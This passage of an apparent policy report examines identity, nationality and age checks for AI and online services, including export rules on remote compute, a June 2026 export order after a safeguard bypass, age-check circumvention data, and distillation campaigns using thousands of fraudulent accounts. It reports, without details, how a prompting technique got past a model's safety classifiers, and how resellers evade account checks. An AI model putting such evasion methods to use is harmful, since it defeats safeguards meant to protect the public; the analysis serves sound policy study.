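- whether anyone in China, Macau or another embargoed country owns or controls the customer, directly or indirectly;
- whether the customer will pass the computing power on to another company that meets these tests;
- how much computing power such companies receive across linked sites;
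- whether the work is a commercial recommender system, of the kind that online shops and social media companies use, which the rule exempts.

The licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered. The bureau also expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check ownership and control as part of "robust due diligence". A Chinese investor's 30% stake in a German company would not by itself make the company Chinese under the headquarters test, but it should prompt the operator to find out who runs the company.

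Suppose a start-up in Singapore wants to rent 2,000 H100s in Norway. It has a Singaporean registration number, office and bank account. Its shares belong to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, and the group's managers all work in Beijing. An operator that checked only the start-up's address would miss the connection with China. To find it, the operator would have to trace the shares to the top of the group and then ask where the group's managers work.

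An operator can't protect itself by not asking questions, because US export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts. Checking only at the start of a contract is not enough either. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that bought its chips to serve European banks needs a licence before it switches enough of them to a Chinese customer. Data centres that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

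Chip exporters have had to check where a buyer's parent company is headquartered since November 2023, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The guidance confirms that this test covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The bureau issued it in May because some exporters had misread an earlier announcement that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq advised companies that had taken the announcement as a general relaxation to re-examine their recent sales. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warned that a sale could need a licence even if the immediate customer had no obvious connection with China.

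Officials had also tried to regulate remote users before November. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, cloud companies were to treat a request for help training one of the most advanced models as a warning sign if the customer came from outside a list of favoured countries. The bureau never enforced this and formally repealed the rule in November 2026. A narrower measure, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, attaches conditions to some chip export licences. The company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other named places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.

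None of these rules requires a data centre to know the nationality of the engineers who log in. The November rule doesn't cover a Chinese citizen working for a French company with a French parent, but the computing power used by a French citizen in a Chinese company's Paris office may need a licence.

### The June 2026 order

The US government applied a test of individual nationality to two AI models in June 2026, and it lasted 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including safety classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few security partners in Project Glasswing.

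Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of this, it placed both models under export controls on Friday 12 June. Anthropic had to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States.

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Its document checks covered only a small share of accounts, and many of them would not have helped because Anthropic accepts documents such as driving licences, which usually do not show citizenship.

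On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. Approving organisations is much quicker than checking each user's nationality, but it does not establish users' nationality, since many American companies employ foreigners. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored it to users worldwide the next day.

The published resolution contains no general nationality check. Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks ordinary programmers' harmless requests more often than before. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quickly report serious ways around those safeguards, and supply staff and computing power for joint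 research.

The classifier addresses the original problem more directly than the order did, since barring foreigners would not have stopped an American from typing the same prompt. The order makes more sense as an emergency measure to limit how many people could reach a model whose safeguards looked doubtful. The shutdown limited access more than the government had required.

Anthropic argues that the danger was small in any case, because every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This does not settle whether officials were right to act on what they knew on 12 June.

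Anthropic would have had to prepare in advance to comply more precisely. A company would need proof of citizenship already on file for every American user to bar foreigners at a few hours' notice and keep serving Americans. Few users would provide that proof for a restriction that might never come, and a company that collected it would be holding millions of passport images.

### Proof of nationality, location and ownership

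Rules about "foreign" users can refer to several different facts, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

| Fact | Usual evidence | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Passport, naturalisation certificate | A foreign passport does not rule out a second, American citizenship |
| Permanent residence | Residence card, immigration records | The right to stay can end after the check |
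| Home address | Utility bill, bank statement, tax record | People move, and the documents are easy to edit |
| Current location | Internet address, phone location | A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be elsewhere |
| Company headquarters | Company register, annual report | The registered office may be a letterbox |
| Ultimate ownership and control | Shareholder lists, ownership registers | Nominees and layers of holding companies can hide the real owner |

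Citizenship can be hard to verify because roughly half of Americans have no valid passport. A birth certificate shows that someone was born in the country, but it has no photograph to compare with a selfie. Citizenship is also not always the right test. US export regulations generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so a company that relied on passports alone would wrongly turn away green card holders. However, Anthropic's description of the June order refers to "foreign nationals", which, taken literally, would include permanent residents.

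A user's current location is easy to estimate but hard to prove. A website receives an internet address with every request and can usually work out the country from it, but a user with a VPN can change that country in seconds. Location also changes when people travel, and it is a poor guide to nationality because millions of foreigners live in the United States and millions of Americans live abroad.

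Selfies and document scans can't establish who owns a company. An investigator may have to trace shares through several countries, some of which keep their registers closed. Percentage tests also leave gaps. If five people each own 20% of a company, none of them reaches the 25% threshold in Egan and Heim's scheme, so the provider has to judge who has substantial control. However, a compute provider has to do this for relatively few large customers, each of which spends enough to cover a day of a lawyer's time. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users can't investigate each of them this way.

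Many customers of AI companies are businesses that build the model into their own products. The model provider may know the business well but not know who is using its products. To enforce a nationality rule, the provider would have to make each of these businesses check its users, or cut them all off, as happened in June.

Even banks are still working out which of these facts they should collect. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed changes to the information that banks must gather about the owners of business accounts. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) reports that the changes concern immigration status and how often banks must collect the information. Banks have decades of experience and can usually take time to open an account carefully, so the same task is unlikely to be easy for AI companies when a user wants an answer in seconds.

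### Is remote access an export?

Export law developed around things that cross borders, such as machines, blueprints and copies of software. But a customer in Shanghai can rent a chip that stays in Malaysia, and when someone in Paris asks Claude a question, only text travels between them and the server that holds the model.

For years the Bureau of Industry and Security did not consider remote access to computing an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. It also held that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use a program on an American server, as long as they could not download the program and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled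 technology.

The November rule largely avoids the question by attaching the licence requirement to the chips, which do cross borders, and to what their owner plans to do with them. It covers chips already in a foreign data centre through the legal term "transfer (in-country)", which includes a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country. On this reading, an operator in Malaysia that starts renting its chips to a Chinese company has transferred them, even though the chips have not moved. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old position but does not entirely reverse it. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so operators may well end up in disputes over what they did before November.

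This approach seems to leave a gap inside the United States. An American manufacturer that sells chips to a data centre in Virginia has not exported them, and the bureau describes the new restrictions as applying to overseas data centres. So a Chinese company might still be able to rent chips in Virginia that it could not rent in Malaysia without a licence. The 2024 draft would at least have required the cloud company in Virginia to identify the customer.

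The June order is harder to fit into the old framework. Fable 5's users could not download the model or see its code, and the bureau used to say that roughly this situation involved no export. The order's application to foreigners inside the country resembles the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's own country. The government could argue that some of a model's answers, such as those containing detailed weapons designs, are themselves controlled technology. That argument might justify blocking those answers, but it is a weaker reason for denying a foreigner help with a tax form.

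One practical argument for the government's position is that someone who can use a model in an attack gets much of the benefit of owning it, and where the model was stored makes little difference to the victim. The old advice dates from a time when remote users could do far less harm with what they rented. But companies have built worldwide businesses on that advice, and they can reasonably expect the government to change it through a published rule rather than an order with immediate effect. In its account, Anthropic calls the episode export controls but does not name the legal provision behind them, and the company's settlement with the government did not test the point in court.

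Congress could resolve much of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the main export control law to let the government regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology the same way it regulates shipments. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. Supporters say it would close a loophole, which implies that current law does not clearly cover remote access. That implication helps anyone challenging an order like the one in June, but it is not decisive, because legislators sometimes write down powers that an agency already has.

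If the act passed, it would let officials make rules, and companies would not know whom they had to identify until those rules appeared. Companies might have to research their corporate customers, as under the November rule, or ask every user for proof of citizenship, as under the June order.

### Ordinary users

Neither US federal law nor the European Union's AI Act appears to impose a general duty on model providers to identify their ordinary users. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to document them and, for the most powerful models, to assess and reduce serious risks. Age-check laws can require a service to establish a user's age, but a service can do this without learning the user's name.

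US sanctions law comes closer to requiring identity checks. It forbids American companies from providing many services to people on the government's sanctions lists, and a company can face a penalty even if it did not know whom it was serving. Providers therefore have a reason to check the names they have against the lists and to block certain countries. But the law does not require an identity check for every customer, and a company that knows a user only by an email address has little to check against the lists. When OpenAI or Anthropic asks an ordinary American for a passport, it is mostly applying its own policy.

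China has gone much further. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that offer internet access, phone service, messaging or a place to publish information to obtain users' real identities, and to refuse service to anyone who will not identify themselves. In January 2023, China extended this requirement to AI through rules on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers must verify users' identities through a phone number, an identity card number or a similar method, and may not let unverified users publish.

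The operator of a Chinese chatbot can usually meet the requirement by sending a code to the user's mobile phone, because the phone company has already checked the owner's identity card. The operator holds only the phone number, but police who want to know who made a request can match it to the name held by the phone company. The check takes users almost no effort and spares the operator from storing passport images, but it depends on a national system of registered phone numbers, and someone who borrows or buys another person's SIM card passes as that person.

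The Chinese rules also serve a different purpose from the American ones. A phone number mainly helps the authorities trace users after misuse. It does not screen out users with dangerous aims, as Anthropic's cyber programme tries to do, or establish who controls a company, as the November rule requires.

In July 2025 China added a voluntary national identity service. A person registers once with the government and receives a code and a digital certificate that websites can accept in place of a name and identity card number. Websites then hold less personal data, but the government runs the service and could in principle see where each person uses it.

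## How well have online age checks worked?

Britain and Australia have run the largest recent tests of online age checks. Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" checks to keep under-18s from seeing pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The requirement covers pornography sites and social media services that allow any of this material. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. A court can fine a platform that fails to do so up to A$49.5 million.

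Both laws have kept some children out. When the checks failed, the service had usually accepted the age a child typed in or never asked for proof. Elaborate tricks caused fairly few of the failures.

### Accounts and children in Australia

Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report from Australia's online safety regulator. They had blocked more than 300,000 others by early March. The 4.7 million accounts must be more than the number of children affected, because Australia has only about 2.5 million people aged 8 to 15. One child may have several accounts, on the same platform or different ones, and platforms had to remove dormant accounts as well as active ones.

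Surveys give a better idea of what happened to the children. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again in March or April 2026. The share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Between those two rounds, the regulator also surveyed 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, and the parents reported a larger fall. But they also said that most children who had an account on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the ban still had one on that platform, as did just under half of those with a YouTube account.

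| Result | What it measures | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 4.7 million | Accounts removed or restricted by mid-December 2025 | No published total |
| 52.4% before, 42.1% after | Children with any account, by their own report | All 803 children |
| About 71% | Children who had an account both before and after | Children in the same survey who had one before |
| 49.7% before, 31.3% after | Children with any account, by their parents' report | All 898 parents |
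| Snapchat 69%, TikTok 69%, Instagram 69%, Facebook 64%, YouTube 49% | Children who kept an account on that platform, by their parents' report | Parents whose child had an account there before |

A fall of ten percentage points in the share of all children with an account is compatible with seven in ten account-holders keeping theirs. Of the 803 children surveyed, 52.4% had an account at the first survey and 37% had one at both, so about 71% of those who started with an account also had one at the second survey. Another 5% had one only at the second.

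The parents may have overestimated the fall. Among parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who didn't know this rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the ban. The parents' survey also included younger children and took place earlier, so the two surveys' results would differ somewhat even if everyone answered accurately.

Children who lost an account often kept using the platform. The share of children who had used any restricted platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Anyone can watch YouTube without logging in, and some children use a parent's or sibling's account, neither of which the law forbids.

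### Declared age

The eSafety Commissioner asked the 357 children who still had accounts how they had kept them, allowing more than one answer. Half (50.2%) said the platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, and 37.1% said their account listed them as 16 or older. Far fewer mentioned a parent's help (10.9%) or a VPN (7.4%). In effect, most of these children kept their accounts because platforms accepted the age they had given, even though the regulator had told platforms that they could not rely on self-attestation alone.

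A child can easily change a stated age. The eSafety Commissioner found that when someone entered an under-16 birth date, some platforms blocked them for only a few hours, then accepted an older one. Most platforms did not apply a stronger check at or soon after sign-up. Some also made it hard for parents to report a child's account. At least one asked for a lawyer's letter to prove that the person reporting was the parent, but asked for no similar proof from someone who vouched that a child was old enough.

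*Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a BMG Research study for the UK government, surveyed 2,299 British children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Over half had encountered age checks that used a tick-box or asked for a birth date, and children thought these checks were the least effective. The most common way of pretending to be older was to give a false date of birth.

### Inference from behaviour

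Some large platforms use age inference to try to correct false birth dates. Four of the nine social media services in the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, used this method first. They asked for a face scan, document or other proof only when the result was uncertain or the software detected a risk. Ofcom has long doubted that age inference works well enough.

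To test it, Ofcom asked the four services how many users they treated as children, then compared the answers with its own estimates of how many children used each service. A lower figure from a service could mean that some children were passing as adults. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's estimates. Part of the gap may come from different counting methods, since Ofcom included people who were not logged in and the services mostly counted accounts. Ofcom did not publish the figures or name the services, so outsiders can't calculate how many children the software missed.

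Inference also takes time, because a child has to use a service before the software has anything to analyse. In Australia, some models appeared to need months to produce a high-confidence result. ChatGPT's age prediction has the same limitation with new accounts. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, accepts inference as a way to find under-13s who have got past a good check at entry, but not as a replacement for it. Ofcom now wants services that use inference to replace it or add a stronger method, unless they can show with reliable evidence that inference is highly effective.

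The services have a reasonable argument for inferring age instead. They told Ofcom that demanding documents from everyone would mean collecting a lot of personal data from young people, whereas inference mostly uses data the services already have. Inference can therefore find obvious cases with relatively little extra data, but because it relies on existing data, it is a poor way to keep a child away from pornography on their first day using a service.

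### Face estimation and repeated attempts

Facial age estimation uses software to guess a person's age from a live image, without needing a name or a document. It is the most popular of the stronger methods and accounted for 68% of completed checks on the pornography services in Ofcom's sample between July and November 2025.

Face-estimation software is good at recognising that a 40-year-old is an adult and much worse at telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. Services can allow for this with a "challenge age", a practice borrowed from shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. A site for adults might admit people the software judges to be at least 25 and send everyone else to a second check. This lets in fewer children but inconveniences more young adults. Of the five social media services in Ofcom's sample that used face estimation to restrict access to adult content,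 four had no challenge age.

In Australia, platforms caused some of the errors themselves. At least one wrote to children who had already given an age under 16 and invited them to take an age check in case they had entered it wrongly. Platforms that offered 14- and 15-year-olds a face scan in this way would have known that the software makes more mistakes near the age limit. The regulator thinks many children probably kept their accounts because of these offers.

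Some platforms let children who fail an age check try again. Vendors generally recommend no more than five attempts, but the eSafety Commissioner found platforms that allowed ten or more. If a check wrongly passes a 15-year-old 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, she has a 41% chance of getting through within five attempts and a 65% chance within ten. To keep her chance over five attempts down to 10%, the check could wrongly pass her only about 2% of the time on each attempt.

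A vendor's error rate for a single scan can badly understate how many children eventually pass after several attempts. If every child had a 10% chance of passing each scan, and the attempts were independent, 41% would pass within five attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, because each scan is of the same face. If the software always passed the same one child in ten and never passed the other nine, five attempts would let through no more children than one. For a group of children with an average error rate of 10%, the real result after five attempts should therefore lie between 10% and 41%.

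Limiting attempts only partly solves the problem. Some platforms offered the same face scan every time they suspected an account, so a child who had passed once could expect to pass again. The regulator wants platforms to switch to a stronger method, such as a bank or ID check, when they suspect an account that has already passed a face scan.

Some teenagers appear to have got past the age checks on dating apps, which relied mainly on face scans. Three of the four dating services that Ofcom examined offered most users only a face scan, and two of the four had no liveness check. In December 2025, 12% of 15- to 17-year-olds online visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the checks. The December sample contained only 118 teenagers, so 12% is about 14 people, and some of them may have got no further than the age check. But the average visitor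 spent between one and four hours on each app that month, which suggests that some got in. The services have since begun to add challenge ages and liveness checks.

### Documents

There is less evidence about document checks. Of the children in the BMG survey who had encountered a request for government ID, 86% thought it would stop people their age, compared with 73% for face estimation. Among children who had pretended to be someone older to pass a check, 11% said they had used a parent's or relative's details and 5% someone else's. Neither the British nor the Australian studies measured how many borrowed or forged documents pass a real age check, so laboratory tests like those of the US Department of Homeland Security remain the best guide.

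Ofcom also has little information on adults whom the checks wrongly refuse. On average, 57.8% of people who completed a check at the services it studied were classed as adults, or as older than the challenge age. The other 42.2% include children and young-looking adults, who may have then passed a second check. Only six of the 32 services could tell Ofcom how many appeals had succeeded, and many had no proper appeals process.

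Identity documents will matter more if Britain goes ahead with its plan to ban under-16s from some social media services in spring 2027. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published on 29 October, considers how platforms could enforce the ban. *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), by the VPN review site VPNLab, reports that Ofcom accepts four methods at 16, compared with seven at 18: photo ID, digital identity services, bank information and face estimation. Credit cards have been dropped, presumably because a British 16-year-old can't have one. VPNLab adds that about 150,000 people aged 16 and 17 have neither a passport nor a driving licence. Some may need to get one, because photo ID is the fallback for the other methods. Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026) notes that many adults will have to verify their age too.

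### How many children get round a check?

BMG found that 39% of children had got round an age check at least once and another 14% had tried and failed, so about three-quarters of those who tried succeeded. Ofcom reports that only 5% of 13- to 17-year-olds had got round a check in the past 12 months. The figures differ mainly because Ofcom asked about stronger checks, such as face scans, documents and credit cards, while BMG's figure includes tick-boxes and false birth dates. BMG also asked whether children had ever got round a check, not just in the past 12 months.

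Both percentages are shares of all children, including those who never faced a check. BMG found that 45% had faced one of the stronger kinds. If Ofcom's 5% all came from this group, about 11% of the children who faced a stronger check got round one. This estimate is rough because the surveys covered different ages and periods, and some children probably did not want to admit to a researcher that they had got round a check.

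| Behaviour | Rate | Out of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a service because it had no check or an easy one | 53% | UK children aged 11–17 | BMG Research |
| Ever got round any check, including a tick-box | 39% | UK children aged 11–17 | BMG Research |
| Ever used a tool that changes apparent location to pass a check | 10% | UK children aged 11–17 | BMG Research |
| Got round a stronger check in the past 12 months | 5% | UK children aged 13–17 | Ofcom |
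| Used a VPN for age-restricted content or features in the past six months | 5% | British children aged 11–17 | Ofcom |
| Used altered images or a disguise | 6% | UK children who had pretended to be older to pass a check | BMG Research |
| Kept an account with a parent's help | 10.9% | Australian children aged 10–15 who still had an account | eSafety Commissioner |

The most common behaviour in the table is avoiding checks rather than getting past them. Of the British children, 53% had picked a website, app or game at least partly to avoid a check. Many were looking for games or messaging apps, not pornography, so the 53% shouldn't be read as the share seeking adult material.

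### VPNs and adults who refuse

VPN use in Britain rose sharply when the new duties began. Ofcom first reported that the number of people using VPN apps each day had doubled to about 1.5 million and then fallen to 900,000 by November 2025. Its July 2026 report replaced these figures with data from another supplier. These show a lasting increase, from 1.2 million daily users before the duties to 2.2 million in Ofcom's latest analysis.

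Neither set of data shows users' ages, but surveys suggest that children make up a minority of the extra million. In March 2026, a quarter of 2,167 British children aged 11 to 17 told Ofcom that they had used a VPN in the past six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. Britain has about 5.5 million children of this age, so 5% is roughly 275,000 over six months, and fewer on any one day. Even if the true number were twice as high, most of the new daily users would probably be adults.

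In one Ofcom survey, 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds who said they had viewed pornography online had used a VPN at some point. BMG's figure for all 16- and 17-year-olds is 31%.

Adults who avoid an age check are better counted as a drawback of the check than as part of its circumvention rate, because it was never meant to stop them. Among current users of online pornography who had refused or got around a check, 96% mentioned a concern about personal data. One participant in another Ofcom study said "there's no way I'm sticking my passport details in a random website". These concerns are reasonable, because there have been leaks of age-check data.

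Some adults stop visiting. In a survey by the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a child-protection charity, 47% of adults said they had watched less pornography since the checks began. A provider that counts only the people who complete its check will miss those who stopped visiting and those who moved to another site.

### Sites that do not check

The 32 services in Ofcom's report completed more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The services included 19 pornography services, nine social media services and four dating services, and Ofcom did not choose them to be representative. The total excludes age inference and counts checks rather than people, so it shows how widely services adopted checks but not how many children the checks stopped.

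Ofcom tracked the devices of 701 children aged 8 to 14 for 28 days each, between October 2025 and March 2026, and recorded the websites and apps they visited. Eight percent opened at least one pornography site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks, and the other half found sites where pornography was openly available. About 87% of all visits to pornography sites lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met an age check and left.

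Five children visited pornography sites both in this study and in an earlier one, done before the checks. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight. One of them, a 14-year-old boy, had visited only Pornhub in the first study but went to 25 different pornography sites in the second. Five is a tiny sample, but it illustrates how a check may reduce visits to one site and also lead some children to others.

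All ten of Britain's most popular pornography sites now check ages, but only 64 of the top 100 did in June 2026. Ten more blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 showed pornography to anyone. A quarter or fewer of the sites with little traffic had checks. Nearly half of the 257 sites that children in the tracking study visited had no age checks. Search engines led many children to pornography sites.

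Website traffic followed a similar pattern. Visits fell sharply at sites that introduced checks in July 2025. Traffic rose at ten of the 17 sites Ofcom examined that never introduced them, including one that went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. But total daily visits to some 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third. The total would have stayed roughly level if everybody who met a check had moved to another site. Some of the missing visitors were probably still visiting through a VPN, because Ofcom's traffic data do not count people who switched one on before browsing.

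American researchers found similar movement after states passed age-check laws for pornography. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg, Ross and colleagues compared Google searches in these states with a "synthetic control", a mix of other states weighted to match their earlier search patterns. In the three months after a law took effect, searches fell by 51% for the largest site that complied and rose by 48% for the largest that did not. Searches for VPNs rose by 24%. The complying site was Pornhub, which blocked most of these states instead of checking ages, so part of the fall reflects the block rather than age checks. Search data also don't show who is searching or what they do next. Ofcom cites two newer US studies, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Brown, Davis and Pope, that looked at site visits and also found users moving to sites without checks.

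The loss of visitors gives a site a financial reason not to comply. Checks have a median cost of about 6p each among the providers that gave Ofcom enough data, but the lost visitors cost more, especially for free sites that rely on advertising. To encourage compliance, Ofcom has investigated the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of those services have since added checks or blocked British users. It has fined seven providers, with a largest penalty of £1.35 million. A site still has legal duties after it adds a check. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Aylo, which runs Pornhub, was doing enough to keep children from its content.

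Some children in Australia appear to have moved between social media platforms. The share of surveyed children who used Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Reddit use also rose, although the ban covers Reddit. The share who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. The study has no comparison group of children outside Australia, so some of these changes may reflect the time of year or the children getting older.

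### Age signals from phones and app stores

Site-by-site checks require thousands of companies to check the same people's ages. A phone's operating system could instead check a user's age once and pass the result on. The eSafety Commissioner already suggests that platforms use a signal from Apple that gives the age range associated with a device. Some do, but others haven't signed up, including some that campaigned for years for app stores to take more responsibility for checking age.

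California will make such signals compulsory under AB 1043, a law signed in October 2025 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. When someone sets up a device, the operating system must ask for the user's age or date of birth, which a parent provides if the user is a child. Apps then request a signal that places the user in one of four groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A developer that receives the signal is legally treated as knowing the user's age range. The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per affected child for negligent violations and up to $7,500 for intentional ones.

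AB 1043 still relies on self-attestation, with no requirement that anybody verify the age, but the age is entered when a device is set up, usually by a parent. A parent setting up a ten-year-old's phone has less reason to lie than a ten-year-old who wants TikTok. Only 4% of British children told BMG that a parent had actively helped them get round a check. The age signal would also address the main cause of failure in Australia, because apps would receive it without having to decide which users to ask. It would cost small developers less than hiring a verification company and would reveal only an age range.

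An age signal from a device has different weaknesses from a site's own check. The signal describes the person the device was set up for, so a child who borrows an adult's tablet is treated as an adult. A teenager who sets up a phone alone can still enter a false date of birth. The California law covers apps, but much of the shift to pornography without age checks in Britain happened on websites. A site that ignores British law today could just as easily ignore a signal from a phone.

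Utah and Texas have passed stricter laws requiring app stores to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. This should give more accurate age signals, but the stores would also have to check adults who only want a weather app. It would also give Apple and Google a great deal of information about users' ages. Ofcom plans to report on age checks in app stores by January 2027.

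### Is a partial reduction a success?

Regulators argue that age checks can be worthwhile even if many children get past them. Australia's eSafety Commissioner says that small effects can still be meaningful across a whole population. If the share of Australian 10- to 15-year-olds with accounts fell by ten percentage points, roughly 200,000 fewer children would have one.

The benefits might also grow. Children want social media partly because their friends are on it, so each child who leaves makes it a little easier for the next to leave. The Australian survey found early signs of this. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. In Britain, Ofcom thinks the short visits to pornography sites show that a check can deter children even when they can find alternatives with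 a search.

Critics reply that fewer accounts and shorter visits do not necessarily mean less harm. In Ofcom's surveys, 70% of children aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks before the duties began, and 73% did a few months afterwards. EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026) reports a similar finding for the first nine months. In Australia, 65.4% of children said the ban had made no difference to them.

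These results do not show that good age checks are useless. Most harmful content reaches British children through social media feeds, where what they see also depends on what platforms remove and recommend. The Australian regulator says the ban has not been fairly tested because platforms have not yet complied with it. This defence is plausible but becomes less convincing with each survey.

Critics also worry that age checks push children and adults towards sites that break the rules. The British and Irish Law Education Technology Association told Ofcom that this can expose people to pirated or illegal material. It cited the American search research as evidence that age checks had strengthened those sites' position in the market. Australian parents know less about their children's social media use than before the ban. If the children who keep their accounts are the ones most at risk, a 20%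 fall in account-holding could reduce harm by much less than 20%.

The surveys so far can't settle this. The Australian study was too small to compare children who lost their accounts with similar children who kept them. The regulator plans to make that comparison with larger samples, in surveys that will continue until late 2027.

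## How often are identity checks on AI services evaded?

The evidence on evasion is weaker for AI services than for age checks. Regulators could ask children whether they had got round a check, but companies that secretly break an AI provider's rules are unlikely to answer a survey. The best substitute is the number of accounts that providers have caught. Anthropic has published several such counts since February 2026. They show that evaders can run thousands of accounts at once, but not what share of attempts succeed.

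### The February 2026 case

Most of these counts concern distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own, less capable model to imitate the answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when a competitor distills Claude without permission.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three wanted Claude's reasoning or its skill at coding and using software tools. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly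 half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The laboratories got access through resellers, which open accounts in bulk and sell access to whoever pays. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. It mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

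Anthropic detected the campaigns by looking at what the accounts did after sign-up. Many accounts sent near-identical requests, and some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and acted in sync. Anthropic says it also matched technical details of the requests to particular DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

### What the accounts had to pass

Anthropic doesn't say which checks the 24,000 accounts had passed. Probably few, if any, faced passport and selfie checks, because Anthropic introduced these for Claude in April, two months after it announced the case. It said fraudsters most often exploited its routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and that it had since tightened verification on all three. The case is therefore mostly evidence about weak checks. The same is true of Australia's age ban, where half the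 children who kept accounts said nobody had asked them to prove their age.

Even with better information about the checks, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic caught would not be enough to calculate a circumvention rate. That also requires the number it missed and the number of attempts the checks stopped. If Anthropic caught 90% of the fraudulent accounts, there were about 26,700 in total, but if it caught 30%, there were 80,000. The number of accounts caught also rises when detection improves, so a company that searches harder may appear to have a worse problem.

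### Later campaigns

Other American companies have reported similar activity. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, according to the legal site Just Security. Google said it had disrupted attempts to use more than 100,000 prompts to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models, according to the security news site The Hacker News. It is even harder to calculate an evasion rate from prompts than from accounts, because one account can send any number of prompts.

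Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, more than Anthropic listed in its February announcement. The table gives the report's figures for the five laboratories with a published total.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | One pool of nearly 5,000, then a second pool |
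| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

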